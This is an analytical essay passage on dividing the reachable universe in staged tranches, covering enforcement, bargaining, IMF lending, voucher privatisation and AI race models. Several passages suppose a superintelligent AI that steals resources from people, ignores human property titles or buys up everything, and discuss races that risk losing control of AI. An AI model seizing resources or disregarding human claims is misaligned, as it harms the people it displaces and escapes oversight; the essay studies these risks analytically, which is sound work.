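| The solar system | 45% | 2.8% |
| A tenth of everything | 48% | 8% |
| Half | 64% | 35% |
| Nine-tenths | 90% | 82% |

A large first tranche serves as collateral, which works best on impatient parties because they care about what they have now. This weakens the case for holding nearly everything back. If the parties want leverage and can confiscate what has been allocated, they should allocate more at the start.

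The solar system adds nothing in this table because the table assumes a party that wants as many galaxies as possible. For people who mainly want good lives near Earth, losing their place in the solar system would be close to the worst possible penalty. It is also the easiest to impose, since nobody could evict a settler from a galaxy a billion light years away.

Confiscation is dangerous if North receives whatever South forfeits, because North then gains by finding South guilty. The treaty could avoid this by returning forfeited systems to the remainder under a rule that doesn't increase the accusers' share, or by giving the systems to someone who had no part in the judgement.

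### Finding out in time

The calculations so far assume that the others learn of a breach at once. Fearon's model includes a delay before detection, during which the cheater gains while its partner still cooperates. Once the partner notices, neither side ever cooperates again.

Suppose, for illustration, that a party gains 0.5 units a year from cooperation and 1.5 from undetected cheating, and loses 0.5 a year once cooperation collapses. Under Fearon's condition, it then stays honest only if its discount rate multiplied by the number of years before the others find out is at most about 0.69. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the others have to find out within about 69 years. News travels no faster than light, so the party would gain by cheating at any star more than about 69 light years from them, even if they responded as soon as they found out.

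Forethought gives a more extreme example. Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, each agree to spend resources on something the other values. Earl keeps his side of the bargain and learns two million years later that Andy never did. Earl can then stop, but Andy has already benefited for two million years. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated.

Exclusion can therefore work within the solar system and perhaps among the nearest stars. Further out, leverage has to affect people before they leave, or depend on what they still want from others close enough to punish them.

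### Small steps and growing stakes

*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) traces the idea of funding a shared project in small steps to the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives the same. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they each divide the million into small payments and take turns, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to keep going.

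North and South can receive the remainder in small tranches, but either could still seize all of it at once. Schelling's method protects them only if each step also limits how much either state can reach, for example because neither has launch facilities that can reach beyond the next tranche.

A cheat can also move in small steps. South might send one survey probe into the remainder, then a slightly larger one, and never do anything serious enough to justify excluding it from space forever. Schelling proposed answering small breaches with small penalties, and penalising visible preparations for a breach. He argued that a country may not believe a threat to end all its foreign aid, because doing so would hurt both sides so much, but would believe a threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse. In space, South could lose part of its next tranche for each unauthorised launch. Small penalties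 also preserve leverage, because once the others exclude South completely, it has no later tranches to lose and seizing the remainder may become its best option.

Starting small can also reveal whom to trust. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who don't know each other's intentions and jointly set the stakes. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. Trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) finds that a strong condition on renegotiation also selects an equilibrium in which the partners start small. A grant summary on Grantome explains that an untrustworthy party may cheat early, while little is at stake, and gives the example of arms reductions, which countries usually agree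 to in phases.

Andreoni and colleagues tested a short version of this. Pairs of strangers played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and both knew the second was the last. Each could keep tokens or give the partner three times as many. Players could propose how to split ten tokens' worth of stakes between the rounds, and a computer chose one of each pair's two proposals at random. Joint earnings were highest with roughly a third of the stakes in the first round and the rest in the second. As they repeated the game with new partners, players moved towards that split, and they earned more from it than players who had it imposed on them.

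If too little is at stake in the first round, good behaviour becomes what Andreoni and colleagues call cheap talk, because an untrustworthy player loses little by behaving well until the stakes rise. A first tranche as small as the solar system could have this problem. South might keep every promise there for a thousand years and still reveal little about what it would do with two billion galaxies in reach. The result comes from students playing for small sums, however, so the one-third figure shouldn't set the size of a tranche. Starting small also doesn't remove the temptation to defect once the stakes rise. *One Step at a Time* (2020) notes that in an earlier experiment where starting small was the best approach, cooperation was still low in the high-stakes round.

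Releasing a tenth of what is left each round conflicts with Watson's pattern of growing tranches, since each tranche is smaller than the last. The parties could combine the two by letting tranches grow for a few rounds, while they learn about each other, and then releasing a constant fraction of what is left.

### Why patient parties may be slow to agree

The condition for cooperation is easiest to meet when the parties are patient, but Fearon argues that patience also makes agreement harder to reach. Two states that would both benefit from a treaty still have to agree on its terms, and each may hold out for better ones. The longer the treaty will last, the more each gains from better terms and the less a year's delay matters.

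In his model, two states choose between two deals, and each waits for the other to give in. In one example, getting the better deal instead of the worse one improves a state's position by 20%, measured from where it would be without any agreement. If both states discount future benefits at 10% a year, they agree within a year 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. With all else equal, the average wait is ten years at a discount rate of 1% and a hundred years at 0.1%.

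These waits come from the least efficient equilibrium of a model that allows only two deals. In standard bargaining models, states that can propose any split and know each other's interests agree immediately. Fearon points out that uncertainty about the other side can bring back the long waits, because holding out is a way for a state to show that it can tolerate delay.

A release that never ends has no last round, but it also gives the parties an endless stream of tranches to haggle over, and nobody guards the remainder meanwhile. Fearon finds that states agree sooner if the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. The parties might therefore settle one tranche quickly and leave open the share rule for later ones. That would weaken the leverage, because South would no longer know what share it stood to lose.

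Studies of international negotiations generally find that disputes over terms are a bigger obstacle than fears of cheating. Fearon warns against reading too much into this, because states don't bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable. Cases where fear of cheating is the main obstacle may therefore never reach negotiations. A treaty over distant galaxies could easily be one of those cases.

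### Loans paid in tranches

Lending by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to governments in financial trouble is a real test of withholding. The IMF usually pays a loan in installments and releases each one after reviewing whether the borrower has met agreed conditions, such as cutting a deficit or reforming a state-owned industry.

Between 1980 and 2009, implementation problems interrupted 414 of 668 IMF programmes, or 62%, and 225 of those never resumed. Reuters' *Malawi's IMF programme ends after only $35-million disbursed* (2025) reports a more recent case, in which a four-year loan of $175 million ended after 18 months without a single completed review. Malawi had received only the first fifth, and the prospect of another $140 million wasn't enough to keep the programme going.

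The interruption rate doesn't measure leverage directly. Each interruption makes the IMF's threat more credible, because it shows that the IMF did withhold money. The programmes that ran smoothly may include many governments that complied only because of the threat. *What Determines the Success or Failure of Fund-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2001) measures interruptions separately from compliance with the conditions. The compliance record is also mixed, as borrowers regularly carry out fewer binding conditions than they promised, and the IMF increasingly granted waivers over several decades. Programmes that demanded more market reforms were more likely to break down. A government in crisis may be unable to comply even if it badly wants the money.

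Losing the IMF's approval costs a government more than the missing tranche. The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable* reports that, in 30 emerging economies, a permanent interruption to an IMF programme raised government borrowing costs by about 3%. This left governments more dependent on the IMF, so many had reason to return. But the higher borrowing costs didn't reliably lead governments to do what the IMF wanted.

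The IMF has also found it hard to cut off borrowers for long. Its official history records that in 1988 the managing director and the chairman of its main ministerial committee agreed that refusing to negotiate with countries behind on their repayments was counterproductive. The IMF's *Many Borrowers; How Many Sizes?* says that prolonged borrowing became "a fact of life" in the 1980s and 1990s, although the loans were meant to be temporary. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the more a country owes relative to its borrowing limit, the more likely it is to get another programme. Countries in deeper trouble may both owe more and need more help, but a lender that is owed a lot also has a reason to keep lending.

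Unlike the IMF, North would lose nothing by withholding South's 45 systems, unless it also depended on South for trade or for help with enforcement. That makes exclusion more credible in space than in lending, at least where North is strong enough to carry it out. But the IMF doesn't have to guard what it withholds, because a borrower can't seize tranches it hasn't received. Even with that advantage, the IMF often failed to secure compliance by withholding money.

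### When one party could take the remainder anyway

If North has a 70% chance of seizing everything, an equal split won't keep it in the agreement. With yearly rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, North needs at least 77% of each tranche to prefer the agreement. South would accept the remaining 23% if its own chance of seizing everything were below about 21%. If North's chance is above 91%, even the promise of every later tranche isn't enough, because North would rather try to seize the remainder now than receive all of it in instalments. With century-long rounds, that threshold falls to 5.5%.

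North then has the leverage. It can threaten to end the agreement unless South accepts a smaller share, and South has little to threaten in return. Fearon's model likewise implies that the state that loses less if cooperation fails can hold out longer, and that a weaker state will accept a more unequal deal because its alternative is worse.

A weaker party would need some other way to deter theft. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligent AI that wants resources, doesn't share human goals, and can either trade with people or steal from them. The AI trades when people can credibly punish theft. Trade also spares it from looking elsewhere for resources, but that benefit would shrink if billions of unclaimed galaxies were available.

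The punishment would have to be enormous. Suppose North has a 95% chance of success and receives half of each yearly tranche. To deter it, the others would have to impose a penalty equivalent to losing about half the remainder. They could do this only if North cared much less about its billionth galaxy than about its safety, trade or standing at home. Many governments probably have those priorities, but an AI or a movement that wanted to fill the universe with one kind of thing might not.

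The parties are more likely to agree to share before anyone knows who will be strongest. Forethought argues that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. If the value of resources grows with their square root, the guarantee is worth about 45% as much as having everything, while the gamble is worth only 20%. Once one side has won, it no longer faces a gamble, so it gains nothing by sharing.

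The winner could simply take the remainder, so such a deal needs some other way to bind the winner. Forethought's William MacAskill is fairly hopeful about agreements made earlier, because rivals could probably detect secret acceleration through spying and respond in kind. He also warns that a country might break its word and pull ahead before its rivals found out, if AI progress became fast enough. A nightwatchman that refused unauthorised launches would reduce every party's chance of seizing the remainder, provided the parties installed it while none was strong enough to reject it.

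## Advantages that early recipients carry into later rounds

A party can keep to the agreement and still be stronger in the second round than in the first. It can use its first share to grow, to arm, or to buy what the others received. This matters little if the treaty fixes every later share in advance and an outside body can enforce it. But if the rule for later shares is undecided, or the parties have only their own strength to enforce it, the first division may determine all the later ones.

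### Outgrowing everyone else

The solar system is a tiny part of the space within reach, but it offers vastly more energy than Earth, so Forethought warns that whoever took it first could outgrow everyone else without using force.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) looks at two ways this could happen, and describes its conclusions as lightly held. One is that growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Once AI and robots do all the work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which produce more output. In the essay's model, output at time t is

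Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose North starts with 60% of the world's output and South with 40%. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, they would stay at 60:40. Under this equation, by the time North has grown tenfold, South has grown only 2.5-fold, and North's share is 86%. When North has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

The model leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others, and would have to limit trade or demand favorable terms. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest only with a concerted effort to stop rivals from copying its technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that even a small nation could do it with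 a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked or embargoed it. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

The other way is to seize unclaimed resources. If a country with 60% of world output took 60% of the solar system, it would secure its lead but not enlarge it. It would become dominant through space only if a modest lead let it take nearly everything, and Forethought is unsure whether that would happen. A head start could have this effect if nobody has divided the Sun's output. If each side doubles its solar collectors every six months and North starts a year before South, North will have four times as many collectors and will hold 80% of the sunlight once all of it is taken. Collectors closer to the Sun could also shade those further out.

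However, North might not need space to win. Earth receives thousands of times as much power in sunlight as humanity uses. If energy use rose in step with output, North's share in the model would pass 99.9% well before Earth ran short of sunlight. In that case, the parties would need to settle the first division before growth on Earth took off, because afterwards only one party would have any bargaining power.

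An enforced first division would limit how far one state could outgrow the other. If two states each owned half the Sun's output, the one that grew faster would reach its limit sooner. It could keep its lead only by expanding into the space not yet divided, or by taking the other state's half while it was still ahead.

### When strength decides the second split

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide the same territory. In each round, one state demands a division, and the other accepts or goes to war. War is destructive and eliminates the loser. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that concedes territory in one round is weaker in the next.

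A small lead in the first tranche could produce a much larger one in the second. Suppose North receives six of the first ten star systems and South receives four, and they later divide the other 90 in proportion to their strength. If strength grows with the square of holdings, North is stronger by 36 to 16, so it takes 69% of the second tranche, or 62 systems to South's 28. With an equal first split, South would have received one more system in the first tranche and 17 more in the second.

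The table shows how many systems North and South each hold at the end, under three assumptions about strength. In the right-hand column, the parties release the 90 systems in three rounds of 30 and divide each round according to everything they hold by then.

| How strength grows | One later round | Three later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of holdings | 68 to 32 | 77 to 23 |
| In proportion to holdings | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
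| With the square root of holdings | 56 to 44 | 54 to 46 |

Whether releasing the remainder in more stages helps depends on how much strength extra holdings add. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about territory. If a little more territory greatly improves the odds of victory, which scholars of international relations call offence dominance, the state that starts out larger eventually eliminates the other or nearly does. If extra territory matters less (defence dominance), almost any starting point leads to a rough balance. Nobody knows which would hold in space, but South would be much safer under defence dominance.

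In Fearon's game, South's original four systems are also at risk. South accepts a demand if holding a smaller share for one round, with the option of fighting from a weaker position in the next, is worth at least as much as fighting now. North demands the most South will accept. Under the same squared rule, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a war would harm South as much as losing one round's enjoyment of everything. North's share then rises from 60% to 61% in the first round, 62% in the second and 75% in the ninth, and South has nothing by about the fifteenth. They never fight, because South always prefers losing a little more to fighting, and greater patience makes each loss smaller.

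This peaceful decline depends on strength changing gradually. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a mountain range, where gaining a foothold on the far side suddenly makes one of them much stronger. The other state may fight to prevent that, since its rival can't commit to not demanding more afterwards.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in wars where striking first is an advantage, and in disputes over places that affect future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each, both sides would prefer some agreements to war, but a large, rapid shift in power gives one side a reason to break them. If the next tranche contained the only good site for launching probes at everything else, South might attack just before North was due to receive it.

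Smaller tranches make such a jump less likely, even when they make the final division more unequal. The states could also bargain over the shift. For example, North might hand over launch facilities before it receives its systems, or accept systems that are far from South's.

Powell adds that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Guarding the unreleased remainder for thousands of years could be expensive, so a slow release schedule might give states this reason to fight even if the balance of power never shifted.

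### Buying up other people's claims

A party can also grow stronger between rounds by buying claims from others. Impatient holders would sell distant claims for very little, so a patient buyer could acquire a great many. In the 1990s, Russia and Czechoslovakia tried something similar on a smaller scale when they gave citizens claims on state companies.

Russia began issuing privatisation vouchers in October 1992. Nearly 150 million people were entitled to a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares at auction, entrust it to an investment fund or sell it for cash, and in 1993 vouchers often sold for less than $10. Many of the funds failed, leaving their investors with little. Workers and managers could also buy shares in their own company on favourable terms. At most companies they chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares, which often left the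 managers in control.

The critic of *AI 2040* cites Russia to show that ownership concentrates when people may sell their claims. But some of the largest fortunes came from a programme separate from the vouchers that people could sell. In 1995, the Russian government pledged stakes in valuable oil and metals companies to banks as security for loans, and didn't repay them. The banks then auctioned the stakes, often to buyers connected to the banks themselves. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped the government from favouring a few bankers in this way. Economists disagree about how much these deals and the vouchers each contributed to the later concentration.

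Czechoslovakia held a first wave of voucher privatisation in 1992, and the Czech Republic held a second in 1993 and 1994. For about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, an adult received 1,000 points to bid for shares. Control became concentrated even though people couldn't sell their points, because they could hand them to investment funds, some of which advertised enormous returns. The funds collected about 70% of the points in the first wave and a little under two-thirds in the second.

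The law barred any single fund from owning more than 20% of a company. Funds could still act together, and some later turned themselves into ordinary holding companies, which the limit didn't cover. Some managers moved a company's assets into their own businesses, a practice Czechs call tunnelling. Economists dispute whether concentration was harmful overall. A large owner has good reason to supervise managers, which could make a company more productive, but a large owner can also loot the company more easily.

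The second Czech wave is a closer parallel to a second tranche than anything in Russia. Everyone who took part received new points, regardless of what they had won in the first wave, and could buy shares only with points. Funds that had done well might have been better known and better informed, but they couldn't use the companies they had acquired to bid for more.

### Rules that could limit the advantage

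The Czech example suggests separating what people own from what they may bid with. If people can bid in a second tranche only with new points, which are issued equally and can't be sold, someone who has bought a million galaxies gets no more points than anyone else. People could still hand their points to whoever makes the best promises, so the treaty would also have to limit how many points one agent could manage.

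A permanent ban on selling galaxies would stop rich buyers from collecting territory, but some owners could still grow richer than others, since one may develop a galaxy while another leaves it idle. The ban would also have to cover disguised sales, such as thousand-year leases.

A waiting period on sales gives people time to learn what a claim is worth before they sell it. The AI Futures Project suggests one, and the United States restricted sales of shares in Alaska Native corporations for a similar reason. In a staged division, the best length depends on the dates of the rounds. If sales become legal 20 years after the first tranche and the second opens after 100, buyers have 80 years to build up holdings that could help them in the second. A ban that lasts until the parties have settled the second tranche would prevent this, but they would have to renew it for each later tranche still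 to be divided.

Parties could evade caps on holdings as the Czech funds did, and this might be easier for digital minds, because one near the limit could copy itself and give the copy the surplus. Caps also wouldn't stop a coalition. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, but a shared ideology or a binding commitment enforced by AI could reassure them.

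The parties could instead give early winners less in later rounds. If North got six of the first ten systems and South got four, giving South 46 of the remaining 90 and North 44 would make the totals equal. This is a strong argument for a small first tranche, because later rounds can equalize the totals only if no party has already taken more than an equal share of the total. With two parties, a first tranche of up to half of everything meets this condition, even if one party takes the whole tranche. With 195 parties, the limit for each is 1/195 of the total, and sole ownership of the solar system would be far below that.

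Such a handicap should count only what each party has received, not what it has built since. Otherwise it would penalise owners who develop their systems and reward those who hide what they have. Getting North to comply is the harder problem. In the example with squared strength, North could expect 69% of the second tranche if the parties bargained afresh, so it would have little reason to accept 49%. The parties would have to agree on the handicap before the first round and have it enforced by something North couldn't overpower.

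If votes on later tranches are allocated by holdings, the largest owners can award themselves more. Intelsat's permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%, and a space treaty could go further and give every person one vote. That would stop people from turning property directly into votes, although rich owners could still pay for campaigns and offer voters favours. Equal votes would also do little for a majority that had no power to enforce the result.

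### The case for letting people sell

All of these restrictions have a drawback, because people want different things. Someone who hopes to stay on Earth might gladly exchange a galaxy a billion light years away for a larger house, and the buyer might want to fill that galaxy with new communities. A ban on sales would leave them both worse off. It could also leave galaxies with owners who don't want to use them, although the critic of the epilogue expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share.

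Defenders of free trade can also fairly argue that a large gap in wealth doesn't make life less comfortable for people who already have plenty. But someone who owned Andromeda could use that wealth to gain an advantage in the next round. If the treaty had already fixed equal shares of every later tranche and could enforce them, there would be much less reason to restrict sales of the first.

A reasonable compromise would let people sell what they have received, but not their place in later rounds or their vote on how those rounds are run. An impatient person could sell a galaxy today without selling whatever they might receive in a thousand years. This wouldn't prevent ownership from becoming concentrated, but people who sold too cheaply would get another chance.

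### Whether later powers would honour the titles

Buyers might also discover that they own less than they paid for. If the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion and people exchanged all of them for Ord's 20 billion galaxies, each galaxy would cost $25,000 on average. The price could be much lower, since most people would rather have a house than a distant galaxy. If people exchanged only 1% of the world's assets, each galaxy would cost $250 on average.

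Sales at a price that low might not be upheld. If a few people bought most of space for a trivial sum, whoever held power a thousand years later could call the auction unfair and cancel the sales, or destroy the owners' probes in transit. Buyers who expected this would offer less, which would make the original sale look even more unfair.

Yukos, for example, was one of the Russian oil companies that passed to new owners through the 1995 deals, at a price many Russians considered far too low. Russian authorities arrested its principal owner in 2003, and its main production business ended up with Rosneft, a state oil company. So the state reversed the sale within a decade, but it didn't distribute the proceeds among the people who had once held vouchers.

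Some sceptics doubt that human titles to galaxies would mean anything after superintelligence. Property depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and an AI much more capable than any government would not need to respect government property records. The Aztecs' claim to their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. Several AIs might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but that wouldn't oblige them to respect ours.

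Property boundaries might still hold, however. Even animals often keep to territorial boundaries, because fighting over every patch of ground would do them more harm than good. AIs might also follow rules that people had trained into them. Or a group of people who controlled such AIs might divide space among themselves and have the machines guard the boundaries. This would preserve property, but only for that group, which might have no reason to recognise anyone else's vouchers or shares.

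Even if everyone respected property rights, people might not keep their property. If the law let AIs own galaxies and AIs invested better than people did, they could buy nearly everything between one round and the next without breaking any contracts.

The nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes could enforce the titles, but they would protect an unfair first division as reliably as a fair one. The parties would therefore need to write the handicaps and limits on sale into the nightwatchmen's rules before the machines left the solar system.

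## Whether a small first tranche leaves a prize worth racing for

If an early lead can grow from one round to the next, the parties have a reason to compete for it before the first round begins. A small first tranche might strengthen that reason, because it leaves most of the value undivided, and whoever is ahead when the parties divide the rest may get a larger share. AI would probably determine who is ahead, so the parties would race to build it and take less care over safety than they would if they had more time.

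The smaller tranches would certainly leave most of the value undivided. If the parties divided only the solar system or the stars within 1,000 light years, they would still have almost everything left to fight over. Whether they would race for it depends on the share rule, what they want, and whether they are thinking about space at all.

### How much rivals would spend

Economists often study races with a contest model that Gordon Tullock developed to explain lobbying. Each rival pays for its effort whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose North spends x and South spends y on a prize worth V. North then expects

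V × x/(x + y) − x.

An extra unit of spending raises North's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so North stops adding to its spending when V times that amount falls to one. If the two states are alike, each spends V/4, and together they spend half the prize's value. With n equal rivals, total spending is (n − 1)V/n, which is 90% of the prize's value for ten rivals and 99.5% for 195.

Let V be the value of everything reachable, and suppose the parties have already divided a fraction f of it equally. With probability q, whoever is ahead later takes all the rest. Otherwise the parties share the rest equally, so the prize they compete for is q(1 − f)V. The table shows what two equal rivals would spend in total, as a percentage of V.

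| Divided first | Being ahead always wins the rest | Being ahead wins the rest one time in ten | The winner takes the rest and the first tranche too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| A tenth of everything | 45% | 4.5% | 50% |
| Half | 25% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Nine-tenths | 5% | 0.5% | 50% |

Suppose the parties divide only the solar system now, but agree on a rule that sets their shares of everything released later. If that rule has a nine-in-ten chance of holding, it reduces spending on the race as much as dividing nine-tenths of the universe at once would. Of the two methods, only the share rule keeps the rest of the universe in reserve.

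If the winner could take what others had received earlier, f would no longer affect the prize. If r is the chance that the winner respects the first division, the prize is q(1 − rf)V. When r is one half, dividing nine-tenths of everything at first still leaves 55% of the original prize. Dividing more at first reduces racing only if the parties expect the winner to respect that division.

Nobody knows what r would be. Sceptics doubt that any property title would outlast superintelligence, and the essay *On Owning Galaxies* takes this view. A commenter on the essay agrees that the survival of property isn't obvious but argues that it is possible, since AI might keep following the specification its company wrote. If both states think a winner would tear up the treaty, they will race just as hard however much of space it divides.

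Rivals spend the most on a contest when they are equally matched. If each unit North spends counts for nine of South's, the two together spend only 18% of the prize, because South has little chance of winning and North faces little risk of losing. Equal shares in the first tranche would keep the rivals closely matched, so they would spend more racing for an open remainder than they would after a lopsided division. The sensible response is to leave less of the remainder open to a race, since a lopsided division would reduce the spending only by letting North win easily.

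Not all of this spending is waste, since a race to build better AI may also produce useful inventions. But rivals racing to occupy galaxies could burn some of the resources they are competing for to speed up their probes, though Forethought says it is "pretty unclear" how much they could waste this way.

### Whether being ahead brings a larger share

If each region belongs to whoever arrives first, as homesteads did in the Oklahoma land runs, q is close to 1. If the parties have agreed on equal halves and a nightwatchman enforces the agreement, q is close to 0.

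Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that it matters less who reaches resources in space first, because trade moves resources to whoever can use them best. They defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. Rockefeller and Carnegie took enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Hoarding a resource encourages other people to invent substitutes, and a government can break up a company that grows too powerful. Goldstein and Salib think that dividing resources into clear, individual, medium-sized holdings tends to work best, even if they go to whoever seizes them first.

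This is a good argument about who will end up using a galaxy, but the first owner still gets paid for selling it, so the reason to race remains. A country that seized a billion galaxies and sold them all to better users would still have collected much of the prize. Substitutes would also be scarce if one party held everything within reach. The United States could break up Standard Oil's monopoly because the government was much stronger than the company.

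### Whether anyone is racing for space yet

Parties race for the remainder only if they expect it to matter. Most governments seem to regard rapid settlement of space as a remote possibility, so the prospect of claiming more of it probably explains very little of the present competition in AI. Governments have other reasons to compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

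An agreement about space would leave those reasons in place. If W is what a state gains on Earth by being ahead, its whole prize is W + q(1 − f)V, and dividing every galaxy today would remove only the second term. Scott Alexander writes at Astral Codex Ten that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years, and America could crush China. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the two countries prevent this by confining AI-driven growth to zones that both monitor. Two states that had already agreed on how to divide space would still need some agreement of that kind.

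However, expectations could change quickly. *On Owning Galaxies* also criticises people who believe that OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies. If many investors came to believe this, they would treat a stake in a leading AI company as a claim on space and want that company to win.

### What the parties want

So far V has been a fixed amount, which assumes that each additional galaxy is worth as much as the one before. That assumption is wrong for most people, and without it the size of the first tranche has a very different effect.

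Suppose again that two rivals split the first tranche equally and the winner takes all the rest. The loser keeps f/2 and the winner has 1 − f/2. The incentive to win is the difference in value between these holdings. For someone with linear wants, who values resources in proportion to their amount, it is 1 − f. For someone with logarithmic wants, who gains the same satisfaction from each tenfold increase, whether from one star to ten or from a billion galaxies to ten billion, it is the natural logarithm of (2 − f)/f. For someone with bounded wants, it is zero if half the first tranche is enough to satisfy them fully.

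The table shows each incentive as a percentage of what it would be if the parties divided only the solar system. The bounded column is for someone content with a million stars.

| First tranche | Bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Within 1,000 light years | 0% | 67% | almost 100% |
| A tenth of everything | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| Half | 0% | 2% | 50% |
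| Nine-tenths | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

Dividing a tenth of the universe would hardly affect the incentive to race for a party with linear wants, but it would remove 94% of that incentive for a party with logarithmic wants. Dividing more than a tenth would add little for parties with bounded or logarithmic wants. If most of the powerful parties are of these two kinds, a tenth is a much better first tranche than the solar system for preventing a race, although it leaves less to decide later.

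A party's appetite for space affects its willingness to take risks differently from its willingness to use resources. A party with logarithmic wants may use a great deal of its resources to move from one star to a billion galaxies, but it won't accept even a small chance of losing everything, because on a logarithmic scale that loss is infinite. A party with linear wants would accept a 49% risk of losing everything for a 51% chance of doubling its holdings.

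A side that wants little may still race. South might be content with ten stars but race for the rest because it fears what North would do with them, particularly if North could use them to outgrow everyone else. South would then be competing for safety, so a larger first tranche would help only if it left South able to defend itself.

### How stakes affect risk-taking in AI

The contest model covers only what rivals spend. A race to build AI could also end in a disaster that ruins everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the risks that competing teams would take.

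Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so lowering its safety helps it win. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

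If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, neither team takes any risk. A high μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

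The formula doesn't include the size of the prize, because Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1. It uses e, which measures how much worse losing is than winning, relative to how much worse a disaster is. A treaty that guarantees the loser something therefore works by lowering e. If two teams with linear wants share a first tranche f equally, the winner takes the rest, and a disaster destroys everything, then e = (1 − f)/(1 − f/2). The table uses this equation with μ = 1.

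| First tranche, if the winner respects it | Enmity | Disaster risk, nobody's capability known | Disaster risk, everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 1.00 | 50% | 67% |
| A tenth of everything | 0.95 | 47% | 65% |
| Half | 0.67 | 25% | 52% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.18 | 0% | 17% |

For parties like these, a small first tranche leaves a prize worth taking risks for. When nobody knows any team's capability, they keep taking risks until the first tranche covers two-thirds of everything. But parties that half a solar system could satisfy would have near-zero enmity from the start.

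The right-hand column is higher because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. The leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability. (When each team knows only its own, their formula still gives two teams a one-in-three risk with no enmity, which is hard to make sense of, since neither would have a reason to cut corners.) The finding is a problem for a treaty that relies on inspectors, because they would learn which side is ahead. It matters less if the inspectors can also stop either side from speeding up, as they do in *AI 2040*.

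Later models divide the race into many development steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that take precautions pay for them and move more slowly than teams that don't. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two careful teams finish together and split the prize, while a team that takes risks loses all its benefits if there is a disaster. Suppose precautions cost nothing, and a reckless team always beats a careful one and takes the whole prize unless there is a disaster. Against a careful rival, a team then does better by being reckless as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%, however large the prize. If the loser were guaranteed 20% of the prize, the reckless team could win only 80%, and the limit would fall to 37.5%.

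*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept limits this high, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with racing as defection. It argues that racing isn't in the racer's interest, because it raises several risks for the racer itself and makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a party that understood its own interests would hold back even with a large remainder undivided, but officials who misjudged their interests could still start a race.

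*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. The unsafe option moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

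Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions held up. People played no more or less safely at 60% than at 90%, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data further, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks than those ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

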